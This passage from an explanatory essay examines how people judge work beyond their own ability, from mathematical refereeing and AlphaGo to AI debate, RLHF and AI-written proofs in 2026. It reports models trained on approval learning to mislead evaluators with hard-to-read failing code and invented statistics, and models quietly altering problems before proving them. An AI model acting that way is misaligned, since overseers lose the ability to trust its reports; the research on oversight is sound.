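Most of the checkers were also close to the author's level, though they might never have found the proofs themselves. Taylor went from refereeing Wiles's proof to helping him repair it, and the people who wrote out Perelman's arguments were accomplished geometers who could supply the steps he had omitted. Expertise alone was not enough in Mochizuki's case, where a Fields medallist and a specialist team could not get past the disputed step. If the gap is real, however, they judged the proof correctly and only the journal's referees failed.

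These cases are not representative. People ran workshops and spent years on these proofs because the problems were famous, while an equally difficult proof of an obscure lemma might get only one referee. The stalemate over Mochizuki's proof is probably unusual too. An anonymous commenter on Woit's blog recalled pointing out eight to ten wrong proofs over ten years. The authors typically acknowledged the gap within days and withdrew the claim after a couple of months if they could not fix it.

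An error in a famous proof can also go unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Heawood could not repair the proof, and nobody proved the theorem until 1976.

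## Experiments with weaker judges and stronger machines

Few mathematicians could have found the proofs of Wiles or Perelman, but a small number of colleagues could follow them. The best machines have for years played chess and Go better than any person, so these games show how experts judge work that no person could produce.

### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, further from the edge than professionals normally play at that stage.

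*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes the move as a complete surprise to the commentators and to Lee. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, called it "creative" and "unique". An Younggil, another professional, found it "rare and intriguing", but also praised Lee's reply and thought the lead changed hands several times afterwards. Lee said he had never felt ahead. AlphaGo's own estimate put it ahead from about the middle of the game, according to DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, while the professional commentators still couldn't tell who was winning.

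The professionals saw at once that the move was unusual, but had much more trouble saying how good it was. Their praise is also hard to interpret. They had already watched AlphaGo win the first game, so they may have been judging the player more than the move, as Hardy may have done with the continued fractions.

Commentators misjudged some of AlphaGo's moves because they used the wrong standard. People usually try to win by a comfortable margin, but AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning by any margin. It would choose a move with a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over one with an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points. Commentators thought its move 167 was a blatant mistake, but AlphaGo may have been giving up points it didn't need. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, by three games to none, but it won the first game by only half a point,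 so anyone judging by that score would have thought the players almost equal.

The match results showed that AlphaGo was stronger than Lee, and confirming a result in Go takes only the ability to count. Expert opinion had not established this beforehand. Experts had found errors in AlphaGo's earlier games, and Lee predicted that he would win in a landslide.

Even results need a large enough sample. AlphaGo beat Lee four games to one, but a player only as strong as Lee would have had a 6/32 chance, or about 19 per cent, of winning at least four of the five games. AlphaGo also won all three games against Ke, which lowers the chance of an evenly matched player doing at least as well over the eight games to 9/256, or about 3.5 per cent. Around the start of 2017, a version of AlphaGo also played 60 online games against professionals without losing, which leaves no reasonable doubt that it was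 stronger than they were.

Winning a game is evidence of the player's skill, but not of the quality of any particular move. One could test move 37 without understanding it by having strong programs play on from that position many times, with and without the move, and comparing the results.

AlphaGo first learned by imitating strong human players. It then played against itself and was rewarded only for winning. If DeepMind had instead rewarded it for moves that professionals approved of, it would probably never have learned to play move 37.

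### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Schut and colleagues asked whether it had learned ideas that people lacked, and whether top players could learn them from it. (A journal version of their study appeared in 2025.)

AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for simple patterns in these numbers that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They called these patterns concepts, and kept only those that another program could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They then found positions that illustrated each concept and used them as puzzles.

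Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, which is close to the top of the world rankings. Each first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
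|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | about 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

Together they improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, chance would produce a difference this large only about one time in 40. But the sets may have differed in difficulty, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations.

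A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the scores measure agreement with a stronger player. That is a better standard than agreement with another grandmaster, though AlphaZero can also be wrong.

The study mostly tested whether grandmasters could find moves, but it also provides some evidence about how well they judged moves. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to a square it could have reached in one move. The grandmaster had moved the bishop there directly. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster called its move "clever" and explained that it lured the pawn forward and left a weakness that White could attack later. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson, and two of four afterwards.

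In the final stage, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. In those cases they had found the move but misjudged it, the reverse of a referee who recognises a correct proof she could not have found.

The grandmasters' appreciation of AlphaZero's ideas may also have been partly deference. They knew the suggestions came from a much stronger player, and the study did not include inferior moves presented in the same way. With such moves, the researchers could have tested whether the grandmasters could reject a bad idea that came with plausible calculations.

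### How a debate works

A chess program can prove its strength by winning, but an AI system that answers a question about history or medicine has no equivalent test. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They took the idea partly from interactive proofs and hoped that each system would expose the other's false claims.

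In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) recount that in early tests, short debates between people did not significantly help judges answer questions about a text they had not fully read. In later experiments, strong human debaters helped but GPT-4 did not.

The first clear success with AI debaters and human judges came from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debates worked as follows:

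1. Two copies of an AI model can read a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words. The judge sees only a question about it and two possible answers.
2. One copy has to defend the right answer and the other the wrong one.
3. In each of three rounds, both write up to 150 words at the same time. After the first round, they can attack each other's earlier arguments.
4. When they quote the story, a program checks the quotation against the text and marks it as verified if it matches.
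5. The judge reads the transcript, chooses an answer and states how confident she is.

Khan and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model defends one answer and the judge can question the model. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time, and the judge didn't know when. The best debaters and consultants wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model chose the most persuasive one.

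| What the judge had | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | about 89% or more | 92.5% |

(The human figure for the whole story comes from an earlier study of similar questions.)

Judges who had read only the debate did almost as well as people who could read the story. They also had a good sense of when they were right. They were at least 75 per cent confident on about two thirds of the questions, and their accuracy on those was 94 per cent. However, the researchers had trained 30 people and kept only 21 as judges, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations.

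Letting the human judges question the debaters did not make the judges more accurate. Katz's questions to Wiles did expose the gap in the proof, but Katz was an expert who knew which steps needed a reason, while these judges did not know what was in the story.

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Debaters gained more from persuasiveness when they were defending the right answer. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer could leave out passages that hurt its case, whereas an opponent in a debate had reason to quote them. When Khan and colleagues examined the human judges' mistakes in consultancy, they found that the most common was failing to get the consultant to produce those passages.

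The quotation checker was essential to this result. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not have detected the invention.

### Less information or less ability

Khan's judges could not answer most of the questions reliably on their own, but only because they could not see the story. Anyone who reads English could have answered them after spending an hour with it. The experiment therefore tests whether debate can supply missing information, whereas a judge assessing work above her own ability may have all the information and still be unable to use it.

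Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of disadvantage on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, using weaker AI models instead of humans as judges. Debate always beat consultancy. On questions where the debaters could read an article and the judge could not, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, though judges did better if they could read the article themselves. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable, debate helped little or not at all compared with answering alone.

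In another version of the experiment, the consultant chose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI systems. Judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so their approval provided no information about correctness. In the equivalent form of debate, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

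Consultancy matters because it is what most people have. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person who is deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge of a consultant. But an ordinary AI system is not wrong half the time, which changes how useful the judge is. Suppose that a judge accepts 95 per cent of right answers and rejects 60 per cent of wrong ones. If half the answers are wrong, she gives the correct verdict 77.5 per cent of the time, much better than someone who accepts everything. If only 5 per cent are wrong, her accuracy is

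0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 93.25 per cent,

and someone who accepted everything would be right 95 per cent of the time. In 100 answers, she would stop three of the five wrong ones and turn away nearly five right ones. This is still worth doing if a wrong answer could kill a patient, but probably not if it would only spoil a quiz.

### Debate experiments since 2024

Judges often have opinions about the questions they judge, though Khan's judges could hardly have had any about an obscure story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19 and chose judges with strong prior beliefs. After debates, people judged 70.1 per cent of the claims correctly. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent, whereas in the 2024 experiment people were more accurate than AI judges in every format.

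*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to testing a difference in ability. One AI model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged it. The researchers could check every verdict by running a program. In three of five combinations of models, the judge did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. These were the combinations in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

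Debate had no effect in the other two combinations. Judges in these checked solutions themselves much less often when a critic was present, as if the critic had already checked for them. Human referees may also check less when they know someone else is reading the same paper.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single independent criticism provided most of the benefit. If this also holds for people, a referee might get most of the benefit of debate from one good list of suspected errors, if she checks them. The result fits Christiano's argument that people can confirm a flaw once someone has pointed it out, at least for problems whose answers a program can check.

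*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports a difference between human and AI judges that makes it risky to substitute one for the other. The difference may depend partly on the instructions. Some of the AI judges were given an artificial belief and told to respond "authentically" from that perspective throughout, which could make any judge stubborn.

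### Training a model on human approval

In all these experiments, the model had finished learning before the judge gave a verdict. AI companies also use people's verdicts to train their models, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings.

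Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF changed human evaluators' accuracy. They used two tasks with known answers: questions about a long passage and programming problems. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

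Wen and colleagues used stand-ins for human approval in training because live ratings would have cost too much. For the passages, they tried one reward model based on people's judgements of similar answers and another based on users' general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

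| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

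The models' actual accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators approved more outputs mainly because they accepted more wrong ones. The false acceptances in the third column come only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the difference can't be due to the trained model attempting harder questions.

The evaluators of the passages were poor judges even before the training. They were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, and random guessing between the two possible answers would have been wrong 50 per cent of the time. A typical passage had nearly 4,000 words, of which most people could read perhaps a fifth in three minutes. In the first row, training the model raised the evaluators' error rate above 50 per cent.

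Evaluators took as much care over the trained model's programs as over the original model's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests, and these programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27 per cent of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58 per cent, but the evaluator's tests exposed only the original model's program as wrong. On the passages, the trained model had become better at inventing statistics and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer.

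Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the rewards, rather than the training method, caused the problem.

### The challenge to Wen's result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that the original experiment did not represent ordinary training. They had planned to build on it, but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

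The cause was in the training code, which cut each passage off after fewer than 500 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage. The trained model could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so the trained model could learn only to sound right. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

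Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chatbot preferences, gave both models the full passage, and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50 per cent. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy remained close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the original result, but perhaps not all of it.

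They repeated only one of the three cases and did not repeat the human evaluation, so there is no corrected figure for how often people accept wrong answers. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products that learned from users' feedback. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check long documents either. But the original paper does not mention this and presents the setup as standard practice.

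The challenge seems to succeed against the claim that standard training makes models misleading by default, but it weakens the measurements of the evaluators much less. The evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model had learned to sound right, even though they could look at the whole passage and the reward model could not.

The error in the training setup may even make the experiment more relevant to work better than the best humans could produce, because a judge who cannot recognise the right answer can only reward answers that look right. But the comparison fails in one respect, because Wen's trained model seldom had the information to find the truth, while a machine better than its judges could find it, and might often do so because the truth is easier to defend.

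### AI judges and the questions they can answer

AI models can be used to test fairly directly whether judging requires the ability to produce, because researchers can ask the same model to answer a question and then grade someone else's answer. Debate experiments suggest that the two abilities are closely related in current systems. In the 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo was both the most persuasive debater and the best judge. In Kenton's experiment, weaker models that weren't missing any information did little better when judging a debate than when answering alone.

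Results from a Polish legal examination support the same conclusion. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that three AI models scored between 70 and 74 points on the exam's multiple-choice test, although the examiners expected more than 90 per cent. When another AI model graded the written work, its marks differed substantially from the human examiners'.

These results don't show that AI judges grade well *only* on questions they can answer. A generally better model could be better at both answering and grading for unrelated reasons. To test the claim, researchers have to compare a judge's grading on questions it can answer alone with its grading on questions it can't. The 2026 experiment on coding and logic suggests that the link between answering and grading is not fixed, since a weak judge did better with help from a good critic, as long as it checked what the critic said.

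How well a judge catches errors also depends on which questions it gets wrong itself. Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 two-option questions correctly, and one grades the other by comparing their answers. If their mistakes are independent, the judge will accept about 4 of the other model's 20 wrong answers. If they learned from similar text and share 15 of their 20 mistakes, it will accept 15, even though its own accuracy is the same.

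AI judges are only an analogy for human ones. A person can spend years refereeing or coaching in a field without producing much, and may become a better judge than her own work would suggest. AI models have usually had far more practice at answering questions than at judging arguments, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that this puts debate at a disadvantage. The order of the debaters also affected the AI judges' verdicts, so Khan's team had to show them every debate twice, with the order reversed the second time.

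Human judges, unlike AI judges, get tired and have careers to protect. An AI judge's success or failure at grading a proof it couldn't have written is therefore weak evidence of how a mathematician would do in the same position.

### Honest mistakes and optimisation against the judge

An honest mistake is there because the author didn't notice it, and it may be easy or hard for someone else to see. Optimisation against the judge removes the mistakes that the judge would notice and keeps the rest. Suppose that a judge rejects 80 per cent of wrong arguments. If an author makes one honest mistake, the judge will probably catch it. But if the author writes 16 different wrong arguments and can tell which ones will convince the judge, the chance of finding at least one is

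1 − 0.8¹⁶,

or about 97 per cent. The judge is no worse than before, but her 80 per cent no longer describes the arguments that reach her.

Neither the author nor the machine has to intend to deceive. Nobody told Wen's programming model to write hard-to-read code. It was rewarded for passing two simple tests, so code that passed them but failed the harder tests received the same reward as correct code.

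Most of the evidence on human referees concerns honest mistakes. The researchers who planted errors in the *BMJ* papers used ordinary faults in method and did not select ones that earlier referees had missed. The gaps in the proofs of Wiles and Kempe were also honest mistakes. Authors do write to please referees, and gymnasts design routines to score well, so some of this work was optimised for its judges. But an author receives a few reports a year, usually from different people, while a model in training can receive thousands of scores from the same reward model.

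The earlier example based on the *BMJ* trial gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Referees in that example found 30 per cent of all errors but only 15 per cent of the harder ones, so an author who learned to avoid the easy errors would halve the referees' detection rate without fixing the design flaws they tend to miss.

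## Experts checking AI-written mathematics in 2026

In most experiments on AI debate and AI judges, the researchers knew the right answers in advance. In 2026 mathematicians began to referee AI-written proofs of research results. They started with organised tests, where somebody already had a proof, and then moved on to publicly announced proofs of results that had not been proved before.

### The First Proof rounds

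First Proof is a series of tests that research mathematicians build from their own unpublished work. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions in *First Proof* (2026) and briefly kept their own answers encrypted while anyone could try AI systems on the questions. The organisers did no formal grading, and they soon found some of the resulting solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", according to the Harvard Mathematics Department.

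One of OpenAI's attempts looked likely to be correct at first, but experts and other readers criticised it and the company reassessed it (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026, *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*). After expert review, OpenAI had about five correct answers out of ten, according to Liu (2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*).

The second batch, in June, was closer to an experiment. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems. The mathematicians who contributed the problems had proofs of at most eight pages, each refereed by another expert. A technical fault lost one of the 40 AI solutions. Thirty mathematicians refereed the other 39, two or three to a solution, without knowing which system had written each one.

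Referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The first two ratings counted as a pass. A referee unsure whether an error called for minor or major revisions had to ask whether she would trust a specialist to fix it without anyone checking the fix.

At least one solution passed for seven of the ten problems. For two others, the best solution needed major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry. The best system got six or seven problems basically right, according to Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026).

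Many solutions gave routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes appealing only to "standard arguments". This is a problem for referees who rely on spot checks. Referees also flagged missing or wrong citations in 23 of the 39 solutions. Three solutions to one problem closely followed a published proof by the geometer Richard Schwartz, and two of them never cited it. One of the referees on that problem was evidently Schwartz himself, so at least one judge could have produced the work.

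Another problem shows what the referees had to do. Take some weights that add up to 1, and switch each one on independently with probability p. For which p is the chance that the switched-on weights total at least p always at least p? Suppose that p is 0.4 and there are three weights of 1/3. The total reaches 0.4 only if at least two are on, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

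which is less than 0.4, so the inequality can fail for this p. Anyone can check a counterexample like this one. Proving that the inequality always holds for some smaller p is much harder. One system relied on a false lemma, which it attributed to papers that don't seem to contain it. The referees found an explicit counterexample to the lemma, and all three recommended rejection.

A second system proved the inequality for p = 1/k and for one more family of values, which appears to be new. All three referees judged this correct. The human contributors had noticed that an existing theorem on a related conjecture settles every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, but the system missed this connection.

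The organisers describe individual verdicts most fully for one problem, on which the referees agreed about three of the four solutions and differed by one category on the other. Their verdicts were not fully independent, because they met in person and could ask one another mathematical questions, though they were told to make their own judgements. They also had a human solution for comparison, but were still impressed by a correct solution to a problem on random differential equations that used a different method from the human one.

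In a third batch, with results on 14 October, each solution received a score from −1 to 1. A blank scored zero, so a wrong proof could score lower than no answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the organisers' results for five systems. ProofCouncil, which academics built on commercial models, got nine of the ten problems right, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven. The other three got four, three and none. Proofs with small, easily corrected errors counted as right. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining these scores with those from June, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

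### An AI verifier and expert readers

Referees are scarce, so it would help if a program could discard most of the bad proofs before anyone read them. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried this on 18 research projects with no known solutions, which seven experts had proposed. Their system uses one set of AI agents to write proofs and another to check them. In one configuration, it wrote 214 candidate proofs, and the AI verifier accepted 17. The experts then accepted all 17.

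The 17 correct proofs are encouraging, but if one accepted proof in six were wrong, a run of 17 correct ones would still happen about one time in 20. The 17 are probably not independent tests, since QED solved only five of the projects and may have produced several proofs for some of them. The results also don't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

A model that can write proofs may still be poor at checking them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a Google DeepMind system with a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad graded Olympiad proofs with only 50 per cent accuracy. An and colleagues found that a model was worse at checking proofs it had written itself.

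### From May to August

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid, for example, has 100 points and 180 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. The model used algebraic number theory to construct arrangements that exceed this limit.

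According to Liu, nine mathematicians verified the argument and wrote an explanation. Explaining a proof is a harder test than approving it, as the geometers who wrote out Perelman's arguments found. Days later, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof, which is further evidence that the conjecture is false.

Some results that summer needed much less expert judgement. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude. The conjecture implies that a polynomial map never sends two different points to the same place if its Jacobian determinant (a measure of how much it stretches volume) is a non-zero constant. Alpöge gave an explicit map that meets this condition but sends two points to the same place. Checking it only requires computing the determinant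 and evaluating the map at those two points, and others verified it in the proof program Isabelle within a day.

In August Alpöge and two colleagues, again with Claude, announced a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a table of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding one had been an open problem for years. A computer can quickly verify the table by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, so no separate proof is needed.

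The ten results that OpenAI released on 1 August were more complicated to check. They came with formal proofs of all ten main theorems and a ten-chapter manuscript. Sienicki and Sienicki read 18 assessments of individual chapters and found that no confirmed error in a main result had survived further scrutiny.

One apparent error had survived until somebody looked at the typeset page. The chapter on quantum games contains a condition on the average of

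P(not Wᵢ | W_D) > δ,

where Wᵢ means winning round i and W_D means winning a particular set of other rounds. The manuscript writes "not" as a bar over Wᵢ. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so a condition on the chance of losing became one on the chance of winning. The altered formula really was open to a counterexample, and the auditors had to withdraw their objection. They had reasoned plausibly about a formula OpenAI had not written.

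The most serious remaining doubt concerns Chapter 8, on a conjecture about the volume of convex shapes. Neither of its two reviewers found a false step, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because the text compressed some of the analysis too much to check. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as incompletely verified.

The two auditors organised the review project they were assessing and took part in some of the reviews, including the one they withdrew. They disclose this, as well as AI's help with the article. The 18 documents did not come from 18 independent reviewers, and three chapters had only one assessment each.

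Later research provides better evidence on some of the chapters. The *closest vector problem* is to find the point nearest to a target in a regular grid in n dimensions. According to OpenAI's theorem, even getting within a factor n^(1/400) of the best distance is hard. A later preprint raises the factor to nearly n^(1/8). If n is 100 million, these factors are about 1.05 and nearly 10. The later theorem is stronger, so if it is correct and uses the same definitions, OpenAI's theorem is also true, even if its proof is flawed.

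### What a formal proof settles

When Lean accepts a proof, it has checked that one exact statement in code follows from the definitions and assumptions in that code. If Lean itself works, nobody needs to recheck the proof line by line. Readers should still confirm that the code contains no extra assumptions and no uses of "sorry", a command that lets an author leave a step unproved. OpenAI's code for the ten August theorems had none in the main proofs.

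People then have to do a *statement check*, which means deciding whether the statement in the code is the theorem claimed in words. This includes checking the definitions, because a proof about prime numbers doesn't establish the claimed theorem if the code defines "prime" wrongly. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes an early formalisation of a famous theorem about primes in which the definition allowed no primes at all. The program accepted the proof, since anything is true of every member of an empty set.

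An and colleagues saw AI models change the problem they were given without saying so. The models added an assumption, weakened the conclusion or proved only a special case, then presented a correct proof of the new problem, which Lean would accept.

A formal proof also doesn't show that the text accompanying it is right. DeDeo and Duede use the example of Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Suppose a text multiplies all the whole numbers up to the supposed largest prime N, adds 1, and concludes that the result is prime because no number from 2 to N divides it. That conclusion doesn't follow, since N = 5 gives 121, which is 11 × 11. Lean has correct proofs of the theorem, but they don't make the text's argument valid.

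Comparing a paper's text with its Lean code is much more work than checking the statement, because the reader has to match up the arguments instead of reading only the final theorem and the definitions it depends on. DeDeo and Duede give the example of a 13,000-word paper with 17 formal results, whose Lean version has at least 910 separate declarations.

No proof program can determine whether a theorem is important or whether it deserves the description a press release gives it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish between the statement in the code, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement the company advertises. The Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills disputes were about whether these three matched.

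### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, asks whether their solutions always stay smooth. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can break down if a smooth outside force drives the fluid. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), about ten thousand AI agents had worked on the proof for 88 hours, and formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

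The official problem has several versions. OpenAI's proof addresses those that include a force, but most people mean the version without one when they refer to the problem. Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, said the problem "has apparently been settled" but promised a slow evaluation. Independent review of the 166-page report was still incomplete in late September.

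On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge published a study showing that the Lean proof did not correspond to the paper. According to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. Liu describes the dispute as partly about whether the formal statement captures the informal one. A mismatch between the statements would be more serious.

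If Hansen is right, the theorem is probably true, but the certificate does not cover the argument in the paper. A mathematician who studies the paper to learn the method, or who reads it quickly because of the certificate, would be reading an argument that no machine has checked.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI also released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which a model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI told Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn papers, that it had published about half of the results without full verification.

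The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI said it had found the error in an internal audit, but Scientific American reported that experts had found it.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (29 November 2026) gives the latest counts. It still lists three withdrawals, and it reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal proof and that some of the corrected manuscripts had contained faults that invalidated their conclusions.

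The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised on the first day are about 2 per cent of the total. That counts only the problems people had found by then, and there could be far more. At two hours each, the average for the *BMJ* referees, one person would need about nine months of full-time work to read all the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or correctable and some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He is most worried about the proofs without Lean code.

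Experts also had to decide what was worth reading. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a prominent user of Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area and thought seven were relevant. Only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him. Hardy took Ramanujan's letter seriously when Ramanujan was a stranger to him, but two of Hardy's colleagues had more or less dismissed it.

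### Yang–Mills

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Their predictions match experiments very closely, but nobody had shown that the full theory exists as a precise mathematical object. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that it does, and that it has a *mass gap*, meaning it predicts no massless particles.

On 26 October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence part. It first gave the proof to a committee of five outside physicists instead of publishing it. Mint reports that on 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. The committee had checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. It also had a 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which its members said they "do not claim to fully understand".

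A statement check lets people vouch for a proof they don't fully understand, and a small group could plausibly complete the check in two weeks. The referees of the Kepler proof had no formal proof to rely on.

A statement check is harder for Yang–Mills than for Kepler. The Kepler conjecture is about balls and density, and a reader can tell fairly easily whether the code defines them properly. The Yang–Mills code has to define what it means for a quantum field theory to exist. A definition that is too weak can look reasonable and make the theorem much easier to prove.

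Woit, who had followed the abc dispute on his blog, objected that OpenAI had proved a weaker kind of existence than the prize requires. The official problem statement, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes "weak existence" by compactness unless the proof also establishes properties of the resulting theory, such as the mass gap and the standard axioms.

In a compactness argument, roughly, mathematicians approximate the theory on a grid of points and make the grid finer and finer. They then show that the approximations stay within certain bounds, which implies that some selection of them approaches a limit. The argument doesn't show that another selection would approach the same limit, or that the limit keeps the properties of the approximations. For example, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are all positive, but they approach zero, which is not positive. Similarly, a sequence of theories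 with interacting particles could approach one in which nothing interacts.

Woit wrote that OpenAI's proof was exactly of this kind and did not separately establish the mass gap or anything comparable, so he called it misleading to claim that the work proved part of the prize problem. He also objected to a larger claim in the announcement, that the model had proved the existence of "completions of the Standard Model", physicists' theory of the known particles. The theory in the proof has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses.

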